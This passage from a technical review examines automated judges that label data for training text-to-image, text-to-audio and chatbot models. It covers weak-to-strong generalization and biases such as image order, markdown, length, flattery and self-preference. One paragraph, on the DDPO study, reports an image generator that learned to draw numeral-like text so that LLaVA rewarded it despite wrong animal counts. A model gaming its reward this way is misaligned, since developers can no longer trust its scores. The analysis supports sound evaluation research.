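Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TangoFlux*, nevertheless used CLAP as the only judge when training a text-to-audio model. In each of five rounds, they drew 20,000 prompts from a bank of 45,000, and the student generated five clips for each prompt. CLAP ranked the clips by their cosine similarity to the prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The student trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO before generating clips for the next round.

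The final model's clips were closer to their prompts by two measures. Their average cosine similarity to their prompts, computed with a different version of CLAP, rose from 0.431 to 0.480. An independent audio tagger, which recognises types of sound, labelled the clips and real recordings, and the divergence between the two sets of labels fell from 1.22 to 1.15 (lower is better).

Hung and colleagues reported separate results for prompts with several events, such as "Birds chirping and thunder strikes". On these prompts the cosine rose just as much, from 0.438 to 0.488, but the divergence fell only from 1.23 to 1.20, so the student improved less than half as much by the independent measure. Labels for a whole clip also can't show whether the thunder came before or after the birds, so neither measure tests the order of events.

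Human listeners judged clips that TangoFlux and three other systems generated from 50 difficult prompts. They put TangoFlux first for relevance to the prompt, with an average rank of 1.1. They did not hear clips from the model before it was trained on CLAP's rankings, so their judgments don't show what that training contributed.

CLAP's pairs did at least as well as human labels in a small comparison. Hung and colleagues trained two copies of the same model for one round each, one on CLAP's pairs and the other on BATON, in which human annotators had marked whether each clip matched its prompt. The divergence ended only slightly lower with CLAP's pairs (1.18) than with BATON (1.20), and CLAP's pairs had the advantage of coming from the student.

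Fresh pairs mattered more. When the student trained on the same pairs in every round, its cosine score peaked by the second round and then declined, while the divergence rose. With new clips and rankings in each round, the cosine score rose until the fourth round and the divergence fell throughout. Hung and colleagues suggest that the student had over-optimised the fixed labels. Random errors may also have contributed, since a student trained repeatedly on the same wrong labels can memorise them, whereas errors in new pairs can cancel out.

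Li and colleagues provide a more direct test. They used GRPO to train the same audio model on each of two judges, CLAP and Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's score was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a clip contained the sounds in the prompt. On clips that people had rated, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.477 for CLAP and 0.589 for Qwen2.5-Omni. A newer Qwen model graded the trained models by the same yes-or-no method, on 1,500 prompts in which sounds overlap or follow one another.

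| Judge during training | Probability of "yes" from the newer Qwen model | CLAP score | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.923 |
| CLAP | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.063 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.064 |

CLAP produced about 70% of the improvement that the better judge produced, and the same gain in sound quality. Its true share may be higher, because the grader and the better judge belong to the same family of models and may make the same mistakes. A judge that correlates only moderately with people can evidently teach a good deal about matching sounds to prompts. Li and colleagues don't report results by type of prompt, so their results don't show whether the CLAP-trained student learned to put sounds in order or only to include the right ones.

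### What students copy from weaker teachers

Research on weak-to-strong generalization examines when a capable model can outperform the weaker model that labels its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this setup as an analogy for a future in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The study measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels could be closed by training the strong model on the weak supervisor's labels.

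In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs from ImageNet. Its labels were 56.6% accurate. They then trained a simple classifier only on these labels, using features from DINO, a stronger vision model that had learned without any labels. The new classifier was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it closed about 40% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and what correct labels would have achieved.

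The students still copied some of their supervisor's errors. In the language tasks, their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if they share some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to reproduce them.

The outcome depended on how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors. In a controlled test on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on labels with the same number of errors placed at random, it became substantially more accurate than its labels. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into the question.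 Students then closed 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

By this standard, an embedding judge's errors about negation are among the easiest to copy. If a prompt includes "no toaster" and the judge keeps preferring images with a toaster, the student only has to learn to draw any object the prompt names, which most of its training has already taught it. Errors about left and right are harder to copy because the arrangement the judge prefers doesn't depend consistently on the prompt.

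Preferences may be a harder case than ordinary labels. When Burns and colleagues trained models to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students closed less of the gap than in the other language tasks. Their experiment also differs from training an image generator, which has to produce something new and then learn from the judge's judgment of it, whereas their supervisors and students predicted labels.

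*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines teachers with a specific systematic error. In one test, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, but most waterbirds in the training photographs appear in front of water. A teacher can learn to rely on the background, and it will then mislabel the minority of birds in unusual places more often than the rest. The student trains on new photographs that the teacher has labelled.

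Their analysis of a simplified model shows that, with enough labels, the student always outperforms the teacher if the minority is equally common in both sets of photographs. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Experiments on four image collections, using models that included CLIP, showed the same pattern. Students of biased teachers gained less when their own photographs were better balanced, because these included more of the cases that the teacher mislabels. A developer who adds many prompts about negation to a training set but keeps an embedding judge could have the same problem.

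Liu, Dong and Lei reduced the damage by training the student a second time, only on the examples where it was most confident, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the teacher less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Mask-GRPO and CLIP-DPO also drop the least certain cases, but they use the judge's scores rather than the student's confidence. None of these filters can remove an error that the judge makes by a wide margin and the student has already learned. In the simplified model, students also gained less when their internal features resembled the teacher's, which is a reason for caution when building a student on its judge's own encoder.

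## The case for generative judges, and the biases they bring

A model can still learn from a judge that is right only slightly more than half the time, but it needs far more labels than it would from an accurate judge. Generative judges are far more accurate than encoders on questions about position and word order. However, they also tend to favour whichever image comes first and captions they wrote themselves. An embedding judge can't have either bias, because it scores one image at a time and writes no captions.

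### Accuracy with one image and two prompts

Su and colleagues gave both kinds of judge the same test. Each item pairs one image with a true prompt and a false one, and the judge is right if it scores the true prompt higher. Keeping the image fixed matters because two generated images usually differ in style and finish as well as content, so a judge could pick the correct one for its looks.

The most accurate generative judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model used without fine-tuning. The score it gave was its probability of answering "Yes". The table also covers VQAScore and a smaller model, Qwen3-2B. All figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50.

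| Test | CLIP | VQAScore | Qwen3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (same words, new order) | 55.4 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| SugarCrepe, detail added | 89.9 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| SugarCrepe, detail replaced | 85.4 | 88.8 | 94.2 | 95.4 |
| SugarCrepe, details swapped | 71.9 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| CVBench, spatial relations | 53.5 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 89.2 |
| What'sUp, position | 48.9 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 97.0 |
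| CVBench, counting | 57.8 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 70.5 |
| CountBench | 82.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 | 85.9 |
| Average of the eight | 68.2 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| Human choices between images | 57.1 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 56.6 |

The gain is largest for position. On the What'sUp photographs, CLIP scored at chance, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong about 3% of the time. If the same accuracy held for generated images, a label for "a dog to the left of a sofa" would be fairly reliable instead of random.

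Counting improved much less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on nearly three in ten CVBench counting questions, and Qwen3-2B was only 2.6 points better than CLIP. VQAScore did worse than CLIP on CountBench, whose web images may have favoured CLIP. Even so, a modest gain in accuracy greatly reduces the data needed. If the errors were random, training on labels from a judge with 70.5% accuracy would take about six times as many pairs as training on clean labels, compared with about 41 times for CLIP.

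These scores measure how well a judge can identify what an image shows. The judge never has to choose between an accurate image and a more attractive one, and most of the test images are photographs. As with encoders, a general preference for one of the two captions could also affect the scores.

The last row of the table comes from ImageRewardDB, a collection of human choices between generated images. All four judges score between 55.3% and 57.1%, so their large differences in visual accuracy had almost no effect on how well they predicted which image people liked. Su and colleagues suggest that VQAScore does poorly here because it reflects how well an image matches its prompt, while people also choose on looks. Scorers tuned on human choices did better, with 61.6% for PickScore and 66.8% for HPSv3, although HPSv3, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost some of the original model's visual accuracy.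 Developers therefore have a good reason to use an untuned generative judge if they want more faithful images, but not if they want images that people prefer.

The form of a judge's output also matters. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on ratings and comparisons, writes a whole-number rating instead of giving a probability. It averaged 77.2% on the eight tests and predicted 60.0% of human choices. A later version, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons at length before it answers, but it averaged 69.6%, barely above CLIP, and predicted 53.6% of human choices. Its training had covered only comparisons between two images, while the test required a rating for one image at a time. Its poor result may therefore be due more to that mismatch than to reasoning.

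### Accuracy with two images and one prompt

In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested judges on the choice they would face in training, which is picking the better of two images. They used a vision-language model to select image pairs from three public datasets, then had people check that one image in each pair was verifiably better. Some pairs differed in the number of objects, and others in their position. Encoders scored each image separately. Most of the larger generative judges saw both images, wrote an analysis, rated each image on a ten-point scale and named a winner. The figures below are percentages, with ties counted as errors.

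| Judge | Counting pairs | Spatial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 43.4 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57.1 | 51.3 |
| PickScore | 67.9 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.9 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.8 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4V | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 78.6 | 80.5 |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is mainly of historical interest. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 56 counting pairs, in which one verdict would change a score by 1.8 percentage points.

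PickScore matched GPT-4o on the counting pairs in the 2024 test, which is surprising for a scorer built on CLIP. It may have picked many of the correct images because they also looked better. In Su and colleagues' test, where each question has a single fixed image and looks can't favor one answer, PickScore got only 52.8% of the CVBench counting questions right. Together, these results suggest that a judge can label counting pairs fairly well without counting, as long as the correct images also tend to be the attractive ones.

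LLaVA-1.5-13B scored far below 50% because it usually gave both images the same rating. Across all the pairs that tested prompt adherence, its accuracy was 10.3% with ties counted as errors and 51.9% with ties left out, so about four in five of its verdicts were ties. The rating scale affected even the strongest models. GPT-4o's accuracy on counting pairs was 67.9% with ratings up to 10 but 51.3% with ratings up to 5, and GPT-4V's fell from 73.2% to 48.3%. A coarser scale probably produces more ties. Scoring images by the probability of "yes" would avoid them.

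Some generative judges detected damage to images very well. Chen and colleagues blurred some images and used an image editor to distort faces, limbs and objects in others. GPT-4o preferred the undamaged version 97.6% of the time, compared with 83.8% for PickScore and 34.4% for CLIP (68.4% with ties left out). This fits the results from Hong and colleagues, whose student models generated more realistic images once the reward included a vision-language model that checked for faults.

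### Which image comes first

InternVL-Chat-1.5's lead in the table is probably an effect of the order in which it saw the images. Chen and colleagues ran three open models on the prompt-adherence pairs twice, once with the better image first and once with it second. InternVL was right 75.8% of the time when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. The 75.8% matches its average in the detailed results that include the counting and spatial scores, so those scores seem to come from a run in which the better image always came first. Its average over both orders was 55.3%, the figure Chen and colleagues give in their main results.

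Qwen-VL-Chat instead favored the second image, scoring 31.1% when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. Idefics2-8B was consistent but inaccurate, scoring 32.6% in both orders.

The judges' written explanations did not guard against position bias. In one example, InternVL compared a clear image with a blurred one for the prompt "A sign in Russian is displayed on a sidewalk", in both orders. Each time, it rated the first image higher and explained that this image was clearer. On pairs that tested image quality, it chose the first image 89% of the time.

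The effect of position bias on a student model depends on how the developer orders the images in each pair. If the order is random, the bias acts much like random label noise and only weakens the training signal. But if the program always puts, say, the newer model's image first, the errors all favor the same model.

The order of the answers now seems to affect judges of text less, at least in the easiest test. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed them to declare a tie. For each model, the shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most 0.04, a bias that Soumik calls negligible.

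When two answers are identical, though, a tie is the obvious verdict. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They showed each judge the preferred answer first, then swapped the order and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Correct with better answer first | Correct verdicts overturned by the swap |
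|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 45.8% |

Qwen3-8B looks like the best judge in the first column because the order helped it. It was right in both orders on only about 47% of the pairs, against 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since a judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair in the same order. But order clearly still affects some recent text judges, including Qwen3-8B, a small model of the kind developers might choose to label hundreds of thousands of pairs cheaply.

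The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and accept a verdict only if both verdicts agree. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% in Soumik's experiment, because conflicting verdicts became ties. That drop is serious in an evaluation, where a tie counts as an error. It is less of a problem for training data, because a developer can drop the disputed pairs and generate more, though each pair takes two queries.

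### Length, formatting and other surface features

Soumik found much larger formatting biases when judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds features such as headings and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, averaged over both presentation orders. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

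Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. On 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide. Asking the judge to reason step by step before judging reduced Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

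Length had no consistent effect across judges. When the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts, Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer it, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the same kind of scale. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. A correction designed for one judge could therefore make another worse.

Zhou and colleagues measured whether such features can override quality. They rewrote pairs so that the worse answer gained a feature and the better answer lost it, and a strong model then checked that the better answer was still better. Extra length overturned 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 30.5% of o4-mini's and 41.2% of Qwen3-8B's. Attractive formatting overturned 22.1%, 13.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Claude and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the unaltered pairs, at about 84%, so a developer could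 not have seen from ordinary accuracy that length would mislead o4-mini nearly three times as often.

Information unrelated to the quality of the answers also changed the judges' verdicts. When the prompt stated that most people preferred the worse answer, Claude reversed 19.5% of its correct verdicts and o4-mini 8.8%. Adding a statement of the writer's race to the better answer reversed 12.7% of Claude's correct verdicts and 25.5% of o4-mini's. Language models therefore can't be assumed to be free of demographic preferences like those described earlier in encoder-based scorers.

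All these experiments used text, so they apply most directly to judges of captions and chatbot answers. Ouali and colleagues require both captions in a pair to have similar lengths, which would also protect against a generative judge that favours long captions. Images have no markdown, and none of these tests measured whether vision-language judges similarly favour a glossy finish or dramatic light.

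### Judges that accept too much

The wording of a yes-or-no judge's prompt can make the judge too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied such a judge. A vision-language model answered questions about video clips, and a second model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was given only text. It compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it.

The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, each ending in a "Yes" or "No" verdict. Ahmad and colleagues kept the video model's answers the same and changed the examples. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of two people on 200 answers from each of two datasets. Another language model settled disagreements.

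| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "Yes" examples made the judge far more generous, but three "No" examples did not make it stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so a majority of "Yes" examples strengthens that tendency while a majority of "No" examples only offsets it. The evidence is limited because only one set had three "Yes" verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types. But a separate test with a single example showed the same pattern, and it included a "Yes" set with the usual mix.

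A generous judge does not necessarily mislead a student. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, the differences that DPO and GRPO depend on stay the same. It matters more whether the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. On NExT-QA, the error counts imply that the generous judge accepted 94% of the answers that people accepted and 76% of those they rejected, a gap of 18 points. With one "Yes" example, the gap was about 35 points, although one of the balanced sets did no better than the generous one. In Rad and colleagues' model of reinforcement learning, a smaller gap slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

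A lenient judge also leaves GRPO with fewer useful groups. When it accepts every output for a prompt, all the scores are equal and the student learns nothing from that prompt. If verdicts were independent, all six outputs in a group would get the same verdict about 40% of the time at an acceptance rate of 86%, compared with about 4% at 56.5%. Scoring outputs by the judge's probability of "yes" instead of its yes-or-no answer would preserve some of the differences between them. Balancing the examples in the judge's prompt adds no overhead and removes the most obvious cause of the leniency.

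Leniency does more direct harm when the same kind of judge grades the student model after training. Changing the examples in the judge's prompt could then look like a 20 or 30 point improvement in the student, even though its answers had not changed.

### Captions that resemble the judge's own

A model that judges captions may favour the ones it would have written itself. This is hard to measure, because a judge that gives its own captions high marks may just write good captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, therefore compared each judge's marks with those of other judges. Twelve vision-language models each captioned 4,500 images, and each scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

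The calculation starts from a table of average scores with one row for each model as captioner and one column for each model as judge. The first step subtracts each judge's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so generous and strict judges become comparable. The second step does the same across each captioner's row, which removes the general quality of that model's captions. Each cell then measures how far a judge's score for a captioner departs from the other judges' scores. A positive number where a model judges its own captions indicates self-preference.

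The number was positive for all twelve models, with and without reference captions. Without references it was 1.08 for GPT-4o, 1.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest value possible with twelve judges is about 3.3, so almost no other judge rated InternVL's captions as highly as InternVL did. The measure is relative, so a judge could get a high number from a small difference in marks if the other judges agreed closely.

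One example shows how the bias can hide an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges scored this caption lower than usual, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, well above its average of 0.761 for its own captions. A judge that misreads an image in the same way as the captioner can't correct the mistake.

Related models also tended to favour each other. Among four models built on Qwen language models, nine of the twelve scores they gave each other were above zero after the adjustment. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training data or network. Koyama and colleagues think a judge probably gives high scores to text to which it assigns a high probability, and models with similar training assign high probabilities to similar text. They could not confirm the cause,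 partly because companies don't disclose how they trained some of the models.

Combining judges reduced the bias. GPT-4o gave its own captions an adjusted score of 1.08, while a weighted combination of five models gave them 0.23. The combination agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o alone on one caption benchmark and slightly worse on another. It requires five models to score every caption, which takes a lot of compute in a training run.

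Koyama and colleagues did not train any students. But if a developer builds preference pairs from several models' captions, a judge with this bias would mark too many of its own family's captions as preferred, and the student would learn their wording and some of their mistakes. Self-preference is less of a concern for judges of images, since most of them can't generate images. But it affects how to interpret comparisons of trained students, such as Li and colleagues' audio experiment, where the grader and the more successful judge were both Qwen models.

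### How biased labels affect the models trained on them

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared biases in training labels with biases in the text scorers trained on them. They studied five features of chatbot answers: length, lists, technical jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

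Four scorers trained on a public collection of preference data chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs on jargon and on vagueness. Three generative judges were also biased. They chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The training labels had a milder bias in the same direction. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used lists, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that human annotators supplied these labels, so the bias did not come from a generative judge. But a scorer learns from labels in the same way whoever supplied them, and Soumik measured preferences much stronger than 54.4% in generative judges.

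Bradley and Terry's formula helps explain how a slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the scorer. A 54.4% share of wins corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 in score. A scorer that learned this lead as a fixed bonus for jargon would choose the jargon-filled answer every time two answers were otherwise equal, because it always picks the answer with the higher score. If a student were then trained on that scorer with β = 0.1, the bonus would multiply the student's odds of using jargon by about six, according to the odds formula from earlier. Real scorers and students won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why a bias too small to notice in individual labels can be obvious in the trained model.

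Labels that penalise the feature can partly undo the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the scorers further on pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature always lost. The scorers' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often the scorers and people chose the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The scorers did about as well as before on a general benchmark.

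*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a method for training image generators, and used the vision-language model LLaVA as one of its judges. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image generator learned to draw writing that loosely resembled the number. LLaVA could read the writing but couldn't count the animals, so it rewarded these images even when the number of animals was wrong.

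The same trick could work on an embedding judge, since CLIP also responds to printed numerals. But the trick may be easier to learn with a generative judge, which reads text better. If the reward instead counted animals with an object detector, like the one Liu and colleagues used, the student would gain nothing by writing the number.

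## What human preference labels reward, and whether data matters more than architecture

Untuned generative judges are good at checking what an image shows but barely predict which of two images people prefer. Developers who want both abilities usually fine-tune a vision-language model on human choices, but the tuned model tends to get somewhat worse at checking images. Su and colleagues blame the data, because people can choose an image for being attractive as easily as for being accurate.

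### How researchers collect human choices

The main datasets differ in who the annotators are and what they are asked. To build ImageRewardDB for *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired trained annotators through a professional company. Each annotator received four to nine images and a prompt that a user had written for an image generator. The annotator rated every image from 1 to 7 for match to the prompt, fidelity (whether objects look right and the picture has no errors) and overall quality, then ranked the images from best to worst. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs.

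In Pick-a-Pic, people judge images for prompts they wrote themselves. Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images at once and not allowing ties, but two images with a tie option gave better agreement and kept users more engaged. A later version of the dataset, which *FestDPO* (2026) still uses, has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

For the first Human Preference Score, Wu and colleagues collected the choices of Discord users who were picking an image to refine, not answering a question. When other people tried to guess which image a user had picked, usually from four, they were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing.

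In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors to build HPD v2, the dataset used to train the scorer HPSv2. Fifty ranked images and seven checked the work. The images came from nine generators and a collection of real photographs. Two contractors agreed on 78.1% of test pairs, but the rate depended heavily on which generators were compared. It was 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, an older and much weaker model, and 62.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against CogView2. High agreement can therefore mean that the pairs were easy to judge.

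Agreement figures from different papers aren't always comparable. Ma and colleagues report 76.5% for their own dataset, HPDv3, and only 59.9% for HPD v2, so they must have calculated agreement differently from the HPD v2 team.

Disagreement between people limits how accurately any scorer can predict their choices. If two people agree on 65.3% of pairs and choose independently, each of them picks the more popular image at most about 78% of the time. Even a scorer that always picked the more popular image would mispredict more than a fifth of individual choices.

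### Why one choice mixes accuracy with looks

Some written instructions tell annotators to put looks first. The guide for HPD v2 says that annotators should rank an image with better aesthetics and fidelity above one that matches the prompt better, and rely more on the prompt when the images are about equally attractive. In the guide's example, the prompt is "A cat with two horns on its head." A clean image of a cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred and badly deformed image.

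Xu and colleagues similarly advise their annotators to give fidelity and harmlessness more weight than the match to the prompt in most cases. The exception is an image that clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in other ways.

These are reasonable rules for finding out which picture people would rather have. But the label for the cat doesn't show whether the annotator missed the horns or noticed the mistake and followed the rule, so we can't tell from the rankings alone how often people overlook a wrong count or position in an appealing image. The separate ratings in ImageRewardDB could help, because an annotator who gave a picture of five signs full marks for matching "four stop signs" probably hadn't counted them. Su and colleagues trained only on the rankings and discarded the ratings.

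Predicting people's choices without the prompt can show how much an image's attractiveness influences those choices. Several of the papers tested an aesthetic predictor, a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder that estimates how attractive an image is. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Guessing | CLIP | Aesthetic predictor, no prompt | Another person | Scorer tuned on the dataset |
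|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord choices | 26.1 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| ImageRewardDB | 50 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| HPD v2 | 50 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

On HPD v2, the predictor was almost as accurate as another person, even without access to the prompt. The instructions and the large differences in quality between the generators may both have contributed. On Pick-a-Pic, where people judged images for their own prompts, the predictor did no better than guessing. How much a label depends on looks therefore varies a good deal between datasets. The predictor also beat CLIP on HPDv3, by 59.9% to 48.6%, probably in part because Ma and colleagues had used an aesthetic predictor to select the real photographs in that dataset.

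The scorers trained on these choices show the same leaning. Wu and colleagues found that their first Human Preference Score gave less weight than CLIP to a direct match between image and text. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than CLIP did, sometimes one that matched the prompt less closely.

The prompts also affect what preference labels reward. ImageRewardDB takes its prompts from DiffusionDB, a large collection of real requests, 28.5% of which contain the word "artstation", the name of a digital art website. More than a third of ImageRewardDB's prompts are about people, and over a quarter are about art. A portrait in a certain style gives an annotator few objects to count. If the number or position of objects decided one pair in twenty, a scorer that guessed on those pairs would lose only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so a developer who checks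 only preference accuracy could easily miss the problem.

### What preference tuning costs

Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as its base model. HPSv3 scored 10.2 points higher at predicting human choices in ImageRewardDB, but 16.6 points lower on Winoground, 11.0 lower on What'sUp and 17 to 24 lower on the three parts of SugarCrepe. It recognised added details in SugarCrepe captions 79.9% of the time, 10 points below plain CLIP. It did slightly better than the base model on only one visual test, CountBench.

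However, Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier model, so some of the difference may come from comparing HPSv3 with a newer model than its base model.

Su and colleagues' own training run avoids this problem. They trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model, on 119,765 pairs from ImageRewardDB. They added an output layer that gives a single number, tuned the last nine layers of the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy on human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while the average over eight visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was on What'sUp, from 91.2% to 73.2%.

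The image encoder didn't change, so the tuned model still received the same information about each picture. Tuning changed only how the later layers turned that information into a score.

### Three remedies that fell short

Su and colleagues first tried lighter fine-tuning, on the theory that a model forgets less if training changes less of it. They either tuned only four layers or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts each update to a small number of new parameters. These versions kept slightly more visual skill but predicted human choices less well, and none came close to the untuned model's visual skill. Visual accuracy was lower early in training than later, so the loss wasn't simply a result of training for too long.

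Another option was to average the tuned model with the original. If φ₀ stands for the original weights and φ₁ for the tuned ones, the merged model has the weights

(1 − λ)φ₀ + λφ₁

with λ between 0 and 1. Merging has preserved older skills in other settings, but here the best preference accuracy still came from the fully tuned model. Visual accuracy fell below a straight line between the two endpoints and was especially poor when λ was small. One possible reason is that the original model has no layer that outputs a score, so every merged model used the output layer from the tuned one. That layer may not have suited a model whose other weights were mostly the original ones.

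The remaining remedy did without a new output layer. It kept the model's probability of answering "Yes" to "Is this a good image of: ...?" and trained that probability on human choices. With w for the preferred image and l for the rejected one, the loss was

−log σ( P(yes | w) − P(yes | l) )

This preserved most of the visual skill, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the usual output layer. The formula may be part of the reason. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 73%, so the model can never assign more than 73% to a human choice, even an obvious one. Multiplying the difference by a constant would remove that limit. But accuracy depends only on which image scores higher, so the limit alone doesn't necessarily make the model's choices worse.

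The result also suggests that some of the damage in the main experiment came from switching to a new output layer rather than from the human labels. But a model with the same kind of output layer can keep much more of its visual skill if the training data includes a different kind of pair.

### Same image, two prompts

Su and colleagues call these pairs CrossPairs. Each has one image and two prompts, one true and one false, rather than two images for one prompt. The scorer learns to give the true prompt a higher score.

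To see why this helps, let r(x, c) be the score of image x for prompt c. Define a(x) as the average score of that image over all prompts, and m(x, c) as whatever is left:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

The image-only part, a(x), covers things such as good light, which raise the score whatever the prompt says. For a normal pair with winner w and loser l, the difference that enters Bradley and Terry's formula is

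r(w, c) − r(l, c) = [a(w) − a(l)] + [m(w, c) − m(l, c)]

Training only needs to make the total larger. If the winner is also the better-looking image, the scorer can do this by raising a(w), without learning anything about whether the image fits the prompt. For a CrossPair with true prompt c⁺ and false prompt c⁻, the difference is

r(x, c⁺) − r(x, c⁻) = [a(x) + m(x, c⁺)] − [a(x) + m(x, c⁻)] = m(x, c⁺) − m(x, c⁻)

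The part of the score that depends only on the image cancels when the same image is compared across two prompts. Suppose the dull picture of four stop signs from the earlier example is paired with the prompts "four stop signs" and "five stop signs". If its grey light lowers its score by two points, it does so with both prompts. The scorer can therefore reduce its training loss only by responding differently to the two prompts.

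A scorer could still take a shortcut through the text, because a general preference for some captions cancels out in a normal pair but not in a CrossPair. If the false captions tend to sound odd, the scorer could learn to reject odd captions without using the image.

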